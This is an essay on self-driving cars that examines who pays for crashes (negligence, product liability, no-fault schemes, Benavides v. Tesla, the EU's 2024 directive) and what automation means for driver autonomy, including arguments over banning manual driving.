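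The law's choice of who counts as the driver may not settle who deserves blame. Suppose two privately owned driverless cars of the same model run red lights, one in Kansas and one in California. The Kansas owner gets a ticket, while in California the manufacturer gets a notice. If both owners maintained their cars and neither could have prevented the violation, it is hard to believe that only one of them deserves blame.

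The law can change what people owe one another. Driving on the left is wrong in Kansas but not in Britain, only because the rules differ. The duty to watch the road also depends partly on the law. If the law lets a user-in-charge stop watching, and the car is good enough to justify it, she wrongs nobody by looking away. Legislators can move that duty from her to a company, and the company has then failed in its duty if nobody is watching the road.

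Traffic laws can't give a user the ability to stop a car in one second, or make an unsafe system safe by authorising it. The British Act allows for the first limit by providing that calling the user the driver does not mean she caused what the car did. Because of the second limit, a minister who authorised a car that was plainly not ready would bear some of the blame for the red lights it ran, and a user who trusted the decision would have done nothing wrong.

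## Who pays for a crash

A ticket or a notice of noncompliance doesn't compensate the cyclist at the crossing, who has hospital bills and months off work and has to claim from somebody. In *Reshaping Liability and Insurance Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Anderson, Brown and Safford say the American system has two aims: to compensate victims efficiently and to make the blameworthy party bear the cost. It has been able to pursue both because it is based on the assumption that a human driver's mistake caused the crash. When software is driving, the party easiest to claim from may have done nothing wrong.

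### Three routes to compensation

Claimants usually sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) says a claimant must normally prove that the defendant had a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. This is easy to prove against an ordinary driver who ran a red light, because drivers owe a duty to other road users and careful drivers stop at red lights. This approach fits the continuity view, in which the user of a self-driving car is a driver like any other. In practice, the user's insurer pays.

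A product liability claim is against the company that made the car or its software. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in the design, the making of a particular car or the warnings that came with it. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. The replacement view supports this route, since the company's product was doing the driving.

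A defect is much harder to prove than a driver's mistake. *A Liability-Based Regulatory Framework for Vehicle Automation Technology* (2023) gives three reasons. Even the engineers may be unable to explain why a machine-learning system did what it did. The company holds the crash data, sometimes including whether the automation was on. And examining source code costs so much that only the largest claims justify it. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, is more hopeful. He points out that faulty software has killed people before, and that victims did not have to find the faulty line of code to establish fault. A car that drives through a red light in clear weather has evidently gone wrong somewhere. But this inference doesn't help a claimant who can't find out whether the software or the driver was in control.

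Under full liability without fault, the claimant has to prove only that the car caused the harm, not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The legislature decides who pays. German law makes the keeper of a car pay for injuries it causes, with few exceptions. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. Supporters of either view could accept this kind of liability. Those who hold the continuity view would make the user or owner pay, and those who hold the replacement view would make the company pay.

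| Route | What the cyclist must prove | Who usually pays | Which view favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach and resulting injury | Driver's insurer | Continuity |
| Product liability | A defect and resulting injury | Maker | Replacement |
| Liability without fault | That the car caused the injury | Owner, insurer or company, as the law provides | Either |

A claimant can often use more than one route for the same crash, and a court may then have to divide the bill.

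### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

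Tesla argued that McGee was the driver and that the crash was his fault alone. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he admitted that he had been speeding and looking down. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group that supports Tesla in the appeal, adds that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers that Autopilot did not replace attentive driving.

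The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it. The plaintiffs did not need to show that McGee had stopped being the driver. Tesla's case matched the continuity view almost exactly, but the plaintiffs' case was closer to the shared-control view than to the replacement view, because it allowed both McGee and Tesla to be at fault.

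In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, and set compensation at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million. The other $86 million or so was McGee's share, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla's total came to about $243 million.

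Burke Robertson (2024) argued that existing product liability law already allows shared responsibility, and that when a driver's misplaced trust leaves too little time to react, the automaker will probably bear the primary liability, perhaps reduced for the driver's fault. The jury did divide the responsibility, but it assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla. That seems reasonable, since he chose to look away from the road.

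The punitive award fits Marchant's (2020) prediction that juries would be especially harsh on automated vehicles and that punitive damages would become larger and more frequent. The award was more than four times Tesla's share of the compensation, although one verdict cannot establish a trend.

### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

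On 9 July the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to enter judgment for the company or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages, or at least cut them to three times the "net compensatory damages". They argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation.

Washington Legal Foundation's brief argues more narrowly against punitive damages. The plaintiffs won on strict product liability, which requires no fault, but Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence comparable to criminal manslaughter. The brief contends that Tesla's conduct was nothing like that, because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla kept improving its warnings and safety features, and McGee was mainly to blame.

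The brief's best point is that no-fault liability is in tension with punishment. Its argument from McGee's larger share of the fault is weaker. If a company knowingly took an outrageous risk with other people's lives, its decision would be no better because a careless driver contributed more to one crash. Meeting industry standards is some evidence of care, but not much if those standards make drivers responsible for keeping themselves attentive.

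The possible results for Tesla differ a great deal:

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $43 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share | $43 million | $129 million | $172 million |
| Cut to an amount equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $43 million | $86 million |
| Punitive damages removed | $43 million | None | $43 million |
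| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in this case. The effect of any cap depends on which compensatory figure the court multiplies. The $200 million in punitive damages is about 4.7 times Tesla's $43 million share, but only about 1.6 times the full $129 million. A three-to-one cap would not reduce the award if the court applied it to the full amount. This is why the word "net" in the states' brief matters.

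The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla on 9 July, and it objects to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". In August, it still listed the appeal as pending.

The case also shows how much a claimant can depend on the defendant's records. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher retrieved it. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge penalised the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An injured cyclist with a smaller claim would probably not have found anyone to retrieve the data.

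### Widen and Koopman's proposal

Suppose a tram driver mistakes a red light for a green one and hits someone. The victim can claim from the driver's employer because the driver was negligent, as Koopman explains with a similar example in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*. If software makes the same mistake and causes the same injury, the victim can no longer make this simple claim. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) notes that negligence means carelessness or inattention, which only human minds can have. The victim would have to prove a defect instead.

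William Widen and Philip Koopman want legislatures to restore the simple claim by creating a legal fiction, the "computer driver". *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) defines a computer driver as negligent whenever it takes less care than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would pay for that negligence. The cyclist would have to show that the car ran the red light, but not why. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) stresses that the standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one, so a manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that many people run red lights too.

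The harder cases are those in which the human and the computer share the driving, which *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) calls the awkward middle. The paper replaces the SAE levels with four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. A car is in conventional mode if a person is steering, even with adaptive cruise control on. It is in autonomous mode if it needs no human attention, as with a driverless taxi. Supervisory mode covers the cases in between, including Level 2 and Level 3.

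Koopman summarized the rules for AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. The computer has the duty of care while it is steering. The duty can return to the human if she ignores a warning from the attention-monitoring system or if the computer asks her to take over. In both cases, she first has a ten-second "safe harbor". Two other rules cover effective driver monitoring and her obligation to intervene when she could reasonably be expected to know that she should.

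Under the rules, the plaintiffs in a case like Benavides could rely on the car's behaviour without proving a defect, because a human who drove through a stop sign and a flashing red light at 62 mph would plainly be negligent. The court would then decide how much of the fault was McGee's. That would still be difficult, because he was controlling the speed with the accelerator while the computer steered.

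The main objection is that self-driving cars don't need special liability rules. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) raises this objection to two Missouri bills that would have assigned liability for both defects and negligent operation, and calls it premature to change how states determine liability for these cars. Burke Robertson's argument that product liability law can already divide responsibility gives the objection some support. So does the Benavides verdict, in which a jury held a maker partly liable although the driver was mostly at fault.

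But that verdict took more than six years and involved a death and $129 million in losses. Suppose a cyclist has lost $40,000 and having experts examine the software would cost $150,000 (both figures are invented). Even if he were certain to win, he might be unable to afford the case. Existing law may produce the right result in a case as large as Benavides, but a claim like the cyclist's may never reach court. Widen and Koopman have the better argument about smaller claims.

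A harder objection to answer is that supervisory mode groups Level 3 with Level 2, even though a Level 3 system performs the entire dynamic driving task. Reason Foundation's *Montana Senate Bill 67 would stall automated vehicle progress* criticised a bill for the same reason, because it grouped Level 3 with Levels 1 and 2. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Koopman answers that what the car must do depends on what its maker expects of the person in it. If she may watch a film, the car has to allow for the time she needs to stop watching. If she is supposed to notice a stopped fire engine three seconds ahead, the car has to make sure she is looking at it.

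This works well as a demand on manufacturers but is less clear as a rule for drivers. At 62 mph a car covers about 277 metres in ten seconds, and a Level 2 driver who reads for that long could say that she did not know she needed to intervene. The law would have to treat looking away as a failure in itself at Level 2 but not at Level 3, which would bring back a version of the border between the levels.

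No American legislature had adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard by May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

### When makers promise to pay

A manufacturer could avoid much of this by agreeing to pay. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking, where crashes happen at low speed and usually cost little.

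Mercedes-Benz has said it takes responsibility while its Level 3 system is driving. On the Center for Auto Safety's podcast, Koopman argued that this means only that people can sue the company over defects, and that the person in the driver's seat keeps the duty of care even while watching a film. He had made a similar complaint to Congress. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) describes a company that told customers they could play video games on the dashboard but would not commit to taking responsibility if the car crashed while they played.

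Koopman is a critic of the industry, and a court might read Mercedes's words more generously. But the distinction matters to the cyclist because the law already lets him sue over defects, so a company's promise to accept liability for them adds nothing. If the company instead promises to pay as a careless driver would, he only has to show that its car ran the red light.

According to Widen in the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Cruise took the position that its robotaxis owe other road users a duty of care. Cruise would then have to pay for injuries its car caused by driving in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. But a company can change its position, and other companies need not take the same one. A statute would protect a cyclist no matter which company's car hit him.

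### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has kept product liability but made defects easier to prove. Member states have to write its new directive, adopted in 2024, into their own law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Cars placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules, so victims will be using both sets for years.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, so the company that wrote the driving system can be liable as well as the carmaker. A maker can also be liable for a defect introduced in a later update, or for failing to supply an update that safety required.

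The cyclist must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. But if he presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if he shows they are likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. These rules address the difficulties with explanation, data and cost that a claimant faces in America.

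In most cases, makers can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter for learning systems, though member states may restrict it. It would not help a company whose cars had already made the same mistake several times.

The directive also differs from Florida law in that a maker's liability to the victim does not shrink when someone else, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. If a European court found a defect on the facts of Benavides and put the losses at the same $129 million, the plaintiffs could claim all of it from Tesla, which could then try to recover part of it from McGee under national law. Because the directive does not provide for punitive damages, Tesla would owe about half as much in total as in Florida, even though it would owe three times as much compensation.

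Many European victims will never need to bring a claim against the maker, because compulsory motor insurance pays them first. The insurer can then pursue the maker and can afford the experts such a claim requires.

### One crash in three settings

Suppose the cyclist's losses in the red-light case come to $300,000. He did nothing wrong, the light was clearly visible and the software failed to stop for it. As in Florida, each party pays only for its own share of the fault.

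At Level 2, the woman should have been watching the road, but she was reading a message. An attentive driver could have stopped, so her negligence is easy to prove. If the cyclist also proves a defect, such as a monitoring camera that failed to detect the woman's phone, a court might divide the fault as the Benavides jury did. The woman's insurer would then pay $201,000 and the maker $99,000.

Suppose a Level 3 car gives her ten seconds to take over, but runs the light after four, while still driving itself. She was allowed to read until the request came. The cyclist would struggle to show that she was negligent, though the law in many American states does not settle the point. JURIST raised the possibility that a court would hold her liable for any crash after the request. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, she would still be inside the safe harbour, and the manufacturer would pay.

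The passenger in a driverless taxi pays nothing for a crash. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) notes that Waymo deploys its automated vehicles only in fleets, so an injured cyclist knows which company to pursue and has no private owner to deal with. The cyclist must still prove grounds for liability, such as a defect or a remote agent's carelessness, unless the law imposes liability without fault.

| Route | Level 2 | Level 3, four seconds into the request | Driverless taxi |
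|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Driver: $300,000 if she alone was at fault | Probably nobody | Company: $300,000, but only if its people were careless |
| Product liability, if he proves a defect | Maker: $99,000 on the Benavides split | Maker: $300,000 | Company: $300,000 |
| Liability without fault, as in Germany or Britain | Owner or insurer: $300,000 | Owner or insurer: $300,000, perhaps recovered from the maker | Company or its insurer: $300,000 |
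| Widen and Koopman's proposal | Maker: $300,000, less the driver's share | Maker: $300,000 | Company: $300,000 |

The rows are alternatives, so the cyclist cannot collect $300,000 from each. At Level 2, the British insurer would pay under ordinary motor insurance because the 2018 Act covers only cars that are driving themselves.

Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* argues that robotaxi companies should pay for every crash involving their cars. A company's costs would then rise with its number of crashes, without a trial over each one. The newsletter counts 15 reported crashes in about 800,000 paid miles for Tesla's robotaxis up to mid-March 2026, roughly four times the rate of minor collisions that Tesla gives for human drivers. Some reported crashes were other people's fault, so charging the company for all of them would sometimes be too harsh.

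Now suppose that the taxi had a green light and was driving carefully, and a falling branch knocked the cyclist into its path. Neither a human driver nor better software could have stopped the taxi in time. The cyclist would recover nothing under negligence, product liability or Widen and Koopman's proposal. Only liability without fault might cover his losses, and only if the legislature had not exempted such accidents.

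## What becomes of the driver's autonomy

The taxi passenger who owed the injured cyclist nothing also had no say in how fast the taxi approached the light. Some people would find that a relief and others a serious loss, because they want different things from a car. At least four of these go by the name of autonomy:

- choosing one's trips: whether, when and where to go
- choosing how the car behaves on the way, such as its speed and the room it leaves a cyclist
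- exercising a skill one values
- having a say in the rules for everyone on the road

*Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) discusses three of these, which it calls self-determination of driving decisions, freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, and influence over public decisions about transport. It covers skill under the first two, since people both express themselves through driving and enjoy it. Skill should be listed separately because someone may not care which lane the car is in and still want to steer.

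Santoni de Sio and Fossa ask what kind of automation would serve each sort of autonomy, whereas most discussions start from the SAE levels and ask what each level leaves for the human to do. Their answers conflict. Driving involves moral choices, such as whether to wave a pedestrian across, so self-determination favours cars that leave part of the driving to a person. They doubt that choosing settings in advance would be an adequate substitute. But a good life through mobility often requires full automation, because people who cannot drive usually cannot share the driving either.

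The conflict is milder while people can choose between cars that extend the driver's control and cars that replace the driver, or buy one that can do either. It becomes acute if the law or the market leaves only one kind.

### What people gain by giving up the wheel

Defenders of the continuity view can argue that handing over the driving often helps people get what they want. Santoni de Sio and Fossa mention people whose age or disability makes them depend on expensive help to reach a job, a doctor or their friends. A self-driving car would let them go when they liked. Commuters would gain time and might be able to live further from work. Someone who commutes by car for an hour a day, 230 days a year, would get back 230 hours.

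These are real gains in autonomy, but they are largest for the people who drive least. A blind woman, for example, benefits from a driverless taxi because she doesn't have to watch the road. Chiodo (2022), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, quotes a safety report in which Waymo promises people "the freedom to get around" and also says that the technology lets "passengers stay passengers". The two statements are compatible, since a person can be free to travel without being the driver. Tesla's promise of freedom to older drivers is harder to keep, because a driver still has to supervise its system.

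The continuity view is therefore right that self-driving cars can extend a person's control over her life, but a further argument is needed to show that she also controls the car.

### What the maker decides

Supporters of the replacement view point out that the company, rather than the user, now decides how fast and how cautiously the car drives and which route it takes. Santoni de Sio and Fossa give the example of someone who wants to avoid certain roads to protect her privacy but may be unable to change the route in time.

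The company can also change these decisions after she has bought the car. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* reports that Tesla brought Autopilot to its existing fleet through a software update in October 2015. That update gave owners a new option, but another could make the car slower or keep it off a road the owner relies on. A company may also refuse a trip altogether or make it not worth taking, as Waymo's freeway pause might have done for someone with a long way to go.

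Matthew Crawford, a political philosopher and motorcycle mechanic, worries that companies will use their control over self-driving cars for their own purposes. Daramus (2021), in *Book Review*, describes a scenario from Crawford's *Why We Drive* (2020) in which a car takes people to their destination only after they agree to watch commercials or make a detour past a shop. This is speculation, but a company that controls the route could impose such conditions unless a contract or law prevented it.

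Ordinary drivers are not entirely free either. They depend on others to build roads and supply fuel, and they have to obey many rules. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* describes the driver as "both liberated and regulated". So supporters of the replacement view have to show not only that a self-driving car restricts its user, but also that the restriction is worse than the ones drivers already accept, or that the wrong people are imposing it.

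### A passenger who is late for a train

Suppose a woman's train leaves in 18 minutes and the station is 20 miles away along an open road. The speed limit is 60 mph, and her car will not exceed it while driving itself. She will arrive in 20 minutes and miss the train. At 70 mph she would get there in just over 17 minutes and catch it.

A driver who wants to go 70 mph where the limit is 60 is partly in keeping with custom. *Autonomes Fahren*, a book on automated driving, observes that traffic on American highways commonly exceeds the limit, and that drivers would be surprised to get a ticket for going a few miles per hour over. But ten over is more than a few, and the braking distance at 70 mph is about 36 percent longer than at 60. Anyone in front of the car would share the risk.

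On the continuity view, she is a driver whose tool has a built-in limit. A lorry driver whose lorry has a speed limiter is still driving, so the cap alone does not make her a passenger. If the car has ordinary controls, she can switch off the automation and drive at 70 herself. She would then be responsible for speeding, as Packin was, and would still be free to choose her speed. This reply does not apply if the car has no pedals or if she cannot drive.

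On the replacement view, a late passenger who wants the car to speed is asking someone else to hurry, and her request is refused. Crawford noticed a mild form of this while driving an Audi himself. According to The New Atlantis' *The End of History and the Fast Man*, he felt that the car treated his gear changes as "a request to be given due consideration when the committee next convenes". The company that wrote the software decided to refuse the passenger's request long before she got in. If the company had let the car speed when she asked, it would be responsible for agreeing, as a taxi driver would, although she would deserve some blame for asking.

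Neither view settles whether the company is right to refuse. The car is enforcing a limit that a public authority set, and she has no right to break it to catch a train. Still, if the limit were only posted on a road sign, she could break it and answer for that, while the software takes the choice away. The difference would matter much more if she were in labour and on her way to hospital.

Now suppose the limit is 60 but the company has set its cars to stay at 52, so the trip takes 23 minutes. She has a better complaint here, because a private company has chosen a different balance between speed and safety from the one the public authority allowed. The company may have a good reason, such as sensors whose range is too short for higher speeds. But some balance between speed and safety is always necessary. Dorf on Law (2026) points out that driverless cars could go anywhere today if they kept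 below 10 mph and were covered in two feet of bubble wrap.

A say in the rules may protect the driver better than a speed setting of her own. Other people on the road would bear the risk of her choice, and they have an interest in the rules too. Santoni de Sio and Fossa make a similar argument about how cars should distribute harm in unavoidable crashes. If each owner chose, the combined choices could systematically put cyclists or elderly people at greater risk, so the two suggest that a body representing everyone should have the final authority. They also want the public to be able to ask whether it needs driving automation at all. They cite a notorious case in which officials asked citizens where a new road should go, but not whether they needed it.

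### Whether to ban manual driving

The public might eventually use its say to ban human driving. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that it should do so once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do. They also think it is unethical to sell driverless cars before they are safer than human drivers.

Sparrow and Howard argue that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others. The public tolerates some danger from cars because it wants transport, but supports laws against drunk driving because nobody needs to be drunk to get somewhere. If a machine could make the same trip more safely, a sober driver would also be adding unnecessary risk. Sparrow and Howard call such a driver "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

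The comparison depends on how much safer the machines are. a16z's *Social robots that save lives* repeats Waymo's own figures from June 2025, in which its driverless cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer with any injury. But Waymo chooses where its cars drive. While California kept them off its freeways, it would have been premature to ban manual driving there, however good the cars' record elsewhere.

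Sparrow and Howard concede that a self-driving car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, because a small share of drivers causes most of the deaths. If ten people each drive a million miles, and nine of them cause one crash each while the tenth causes 11, the average is two. A self-driving car that causes 1.5 crashes per million miles is safer than that average but less safe than nine of the ten drivers.

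| Who has to use the self-driving car | Total crashes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 |
| Everybody | 15 |
| Only the dangerous driver | 10.5 |

With these invented numbers, the best policy is to take away the tenth person's licence and let the others keep theirs. Sparrow and Howard reply that engineers will soon progress from cars that are safer than the average driver to cars that are safer than the best, and that governments should in any case try to save the most lives. If cars become that safe, the case for a selective ban disappears. Until then, a selective ban is better than a general one, provided the authorities can identify dangerous drivers before they kill someone.

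An opponent of a ban on human driving can argue that a single careful driver imposes too little risk to violate anyone's rights. Suppose driving to work carries ten units of risk to other people and being driven there by software carries two. A commuter who drives herself then adds eight units. Someone who drives for pleasure, when she could have stayed at home, adds all ten. Hardly anyone thinks she wrongs her neighbours by doing so, and if she doesn't, it is hard to see how the commuter could.

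In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that the risk of traffic is not negligible and that people do not accept such risks without some compensation. At present, the people whom drivers endanger also benefit from everyone being able to get around by car. If self-driving cars provided the same mobility, other road users would get much less in return for the extra danger of manual driving.

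Driving for pleasure is still a problem for supporters of a ban, because consistency seems to require them to condemn it too. They can accept this and say that it will also become wrong once people have safer ways to travel. Bhargava and Berkey note in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that most philosophers would reject a theory of risk if it implied that driving was wrong. But those philosophers formed that conviction when the only alternative to human drivers was having no cars.

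The disagreement is partly about what laws are for. If the state may forbid only what violates somebody's rights, the tiny risk from each trip counts against a ban on human driving. If it may also act to prevent many deaths for which no one in particular is to blame, the total number of deaths matters more. Sparrow and Howard put road deaths at 1.25 million a year worldwide. A small risk on each trip can add up to an enormous number of deaths, and governments already regulate many things on that basis, from vehicle standards to road design. The second position therefore seems more plausible, though it does not establish that a ban is worth the loss to people who love driving.

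Sparrow and Howard's argument also seems to prove that cars should have speed limiters, which most of the public has never demanded. They answer that people see a limiter as a restriction and a driverless car as an improvement. This may predict public opinion well, but it isn't a moral reason to treat the two differently. A ban on driving restricts someone who wants to drive much more than a limiter does.

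### Wrong without being illegal

Manual driving might become wrong while it is still legal. Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, compares it to surgery without anaesthetic, which was acceptable only until ether and chloroform became available. On Turner's principle, it is wrong to continue a practice that does significant harm once there is an affordable, accessible and functionally equivalent alternative that does significantly less. Turner adds that a practice can be wrong without deserving a legal ban, although the principle can justify a mandate when people fail to switch voluntarily.

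These conditions would excuse many drivers for a long time. A driverless taxi in Phoenix is no alternative for a farmer a hundred miles away, and most people cannot afford a private self-driving car that costs twice as much as an ordinary one.

Even Sparrow and Howard do not expect governments to outlaw all manual driving at once, because people keep their cars for about a decade. They consider two milder laws more plausible. One would require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual option. The other would ban manual driving on public roads in any car that can drive itself. The second law would let people keep driving dangerous old cars but not safer new ones, which might discourage them from buying the safer cars.

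People could lose the choice to drive even without a ban. Sparrow and Howard expect manual driving to become more expensive to insure, and they think a court might find a person negligent for driving when the software was safer. Crawford also expects pressure from insurers and adds that driverless cars might get priority where road space is scarce. A driver priced off the road would lose as much freedom as under a ban, without having had the chance to vote on it.

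### Crawford's defence of skill

Matthew Crawford thinks the debate about safety leaves out what driving does for the driver. Front Porch Republic's *Cultivating the Skills that Freedom Requires in Matthew Crawford’s Why We Drive* (2020) reports his claim that driverless cars are part of a wider shift from expecting people to be competent to promising them safety and comfort. A driver has to judge distances, anticipate what strangers will do and restrain herself when somebody cuts in. Crawford holds that virtues, like practical skills, waste away without exercise. On this account, people who are driven everywhere would become worse at looking after themselves and at dealing with one another.

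Crawford connects the driver's autonomy with politics. The Claremont Review of Books describes two levels of self-government in his book: controlling one's own car and deciding "what sort of regime of mobility we will inhabit". Crawford fears that people who get used to deferring to machines on the road will also defer to the companies and officials who run those machines.

His account explains how the same technology can increase a blind person's autonomy and reduce an enthusiast's. It also exposes a weakness in Turner's principle. When Turner considers whether virtual tourism could make real travel wrong, one reply is that physical presence may be essential to tourism. A keen driver can likewise say that steering is essential to driving, so that for her, riding in a self-driving car is no more equivalent to driving than watching a film of Venice is to going there. Turner could answer that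 the principle requires less equivalence when the harm is as severe as road deaths.

The main difficulty for Crawford is that a skill's value to a driver does not explain why a pedestrian should face a greater risk so that the driver can practise it. We let people climb dangerous mountains, but mostly at their own risk. Driving is also not the only way to learn judgement and self-restraint. A commentator in The New Atlantis, responding to an essay by Nicholas Carr about what people lose through automation, says that we cannot weigh the loss without knowing what people would do with the freedom they gained. Someone who looked out of the window might learn more about her city than she did at the wheel, though she would probably learn less if she spent the hour answering email.

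Müller and Gogoll want to reconcile the ban with people's fondness for driving, and their ban covers only regular traffic, which would leave room for racetracks and closed roads. Crawford could object that a track offers the pleasure of speed without the daily give-and-take among strangers. But one of his best examples comes from an organised event, a 250-mile desert race in Nevada. The New Atlantis describes how the drivers kept to a strict speed limit through a small town, with only their honour to enforce it. If people can learn that kind of restraint at a race, preserving it doesn't require keeping every commuter at the wheel.

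A ban on human driving would still be a loss for people who enjoy driving well and have never hurt anyone, and its supporters should admit this instead of calling the ban an upgrade. But if self-driving cars prevent most road deaths and are available to nearly everyone, it is hard to justify allowing those deaths for the sake of the skill.

### Directing the car and answering for it

People who still have some choice may want to direct the car without being responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and Fossa say that treating people as free moral agents also means holding them responsible to the extent that they can exercise that freedom. If so, the late passenger's responsibility should depend on which decisions she actually made.

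| What she decides | Can she disclaim the result? |
|---|---|
| To go to the station | Yes, unless it was plainly unsafe to set off |
| To use a brisker driving style that the maker offers | Mostly, if she had no reason to think it was dangerous |
| To have the car do 70 in a 60 mph zone | No, though a maker that offered the option shares the blame |
| To take the wheel | No |

The first row explains why a self-driving car suits the blind woman so well. She keeps the freedom she cares about and gives up responsibility for driving that she could never have done. The car doesn't suit the enthusiast in the same way, because he wants to do the driving himself.

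A user is most likely to want both in the third row. Suppose the woman tells the car to do 70 and it hits a cyclist it would have missed at 60. She chose the speed, knew it was illegal and could foresee that it made a crash worse. Leaving the steering to the software would not excuse her. But if the car mistook the cyclist for a shadow and would have hit him at any speed, the company should answer for that mistake, and she should answer for the speed, which at most made his injuries worse.

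The second row depends on what the company tells her. Suppose its brisk style injures someone every two million miles and its gentle style every three million. If she knows this and picks the brisk style to save two minutes, she has knowingly put other people at greater risk for very little. If the menu shows only the word "brisk", she has chosen a driving style without knowing how much riskier it is. The company has the figures and decided to offer the style, so it can't use her choice to shift the responsibility to her.
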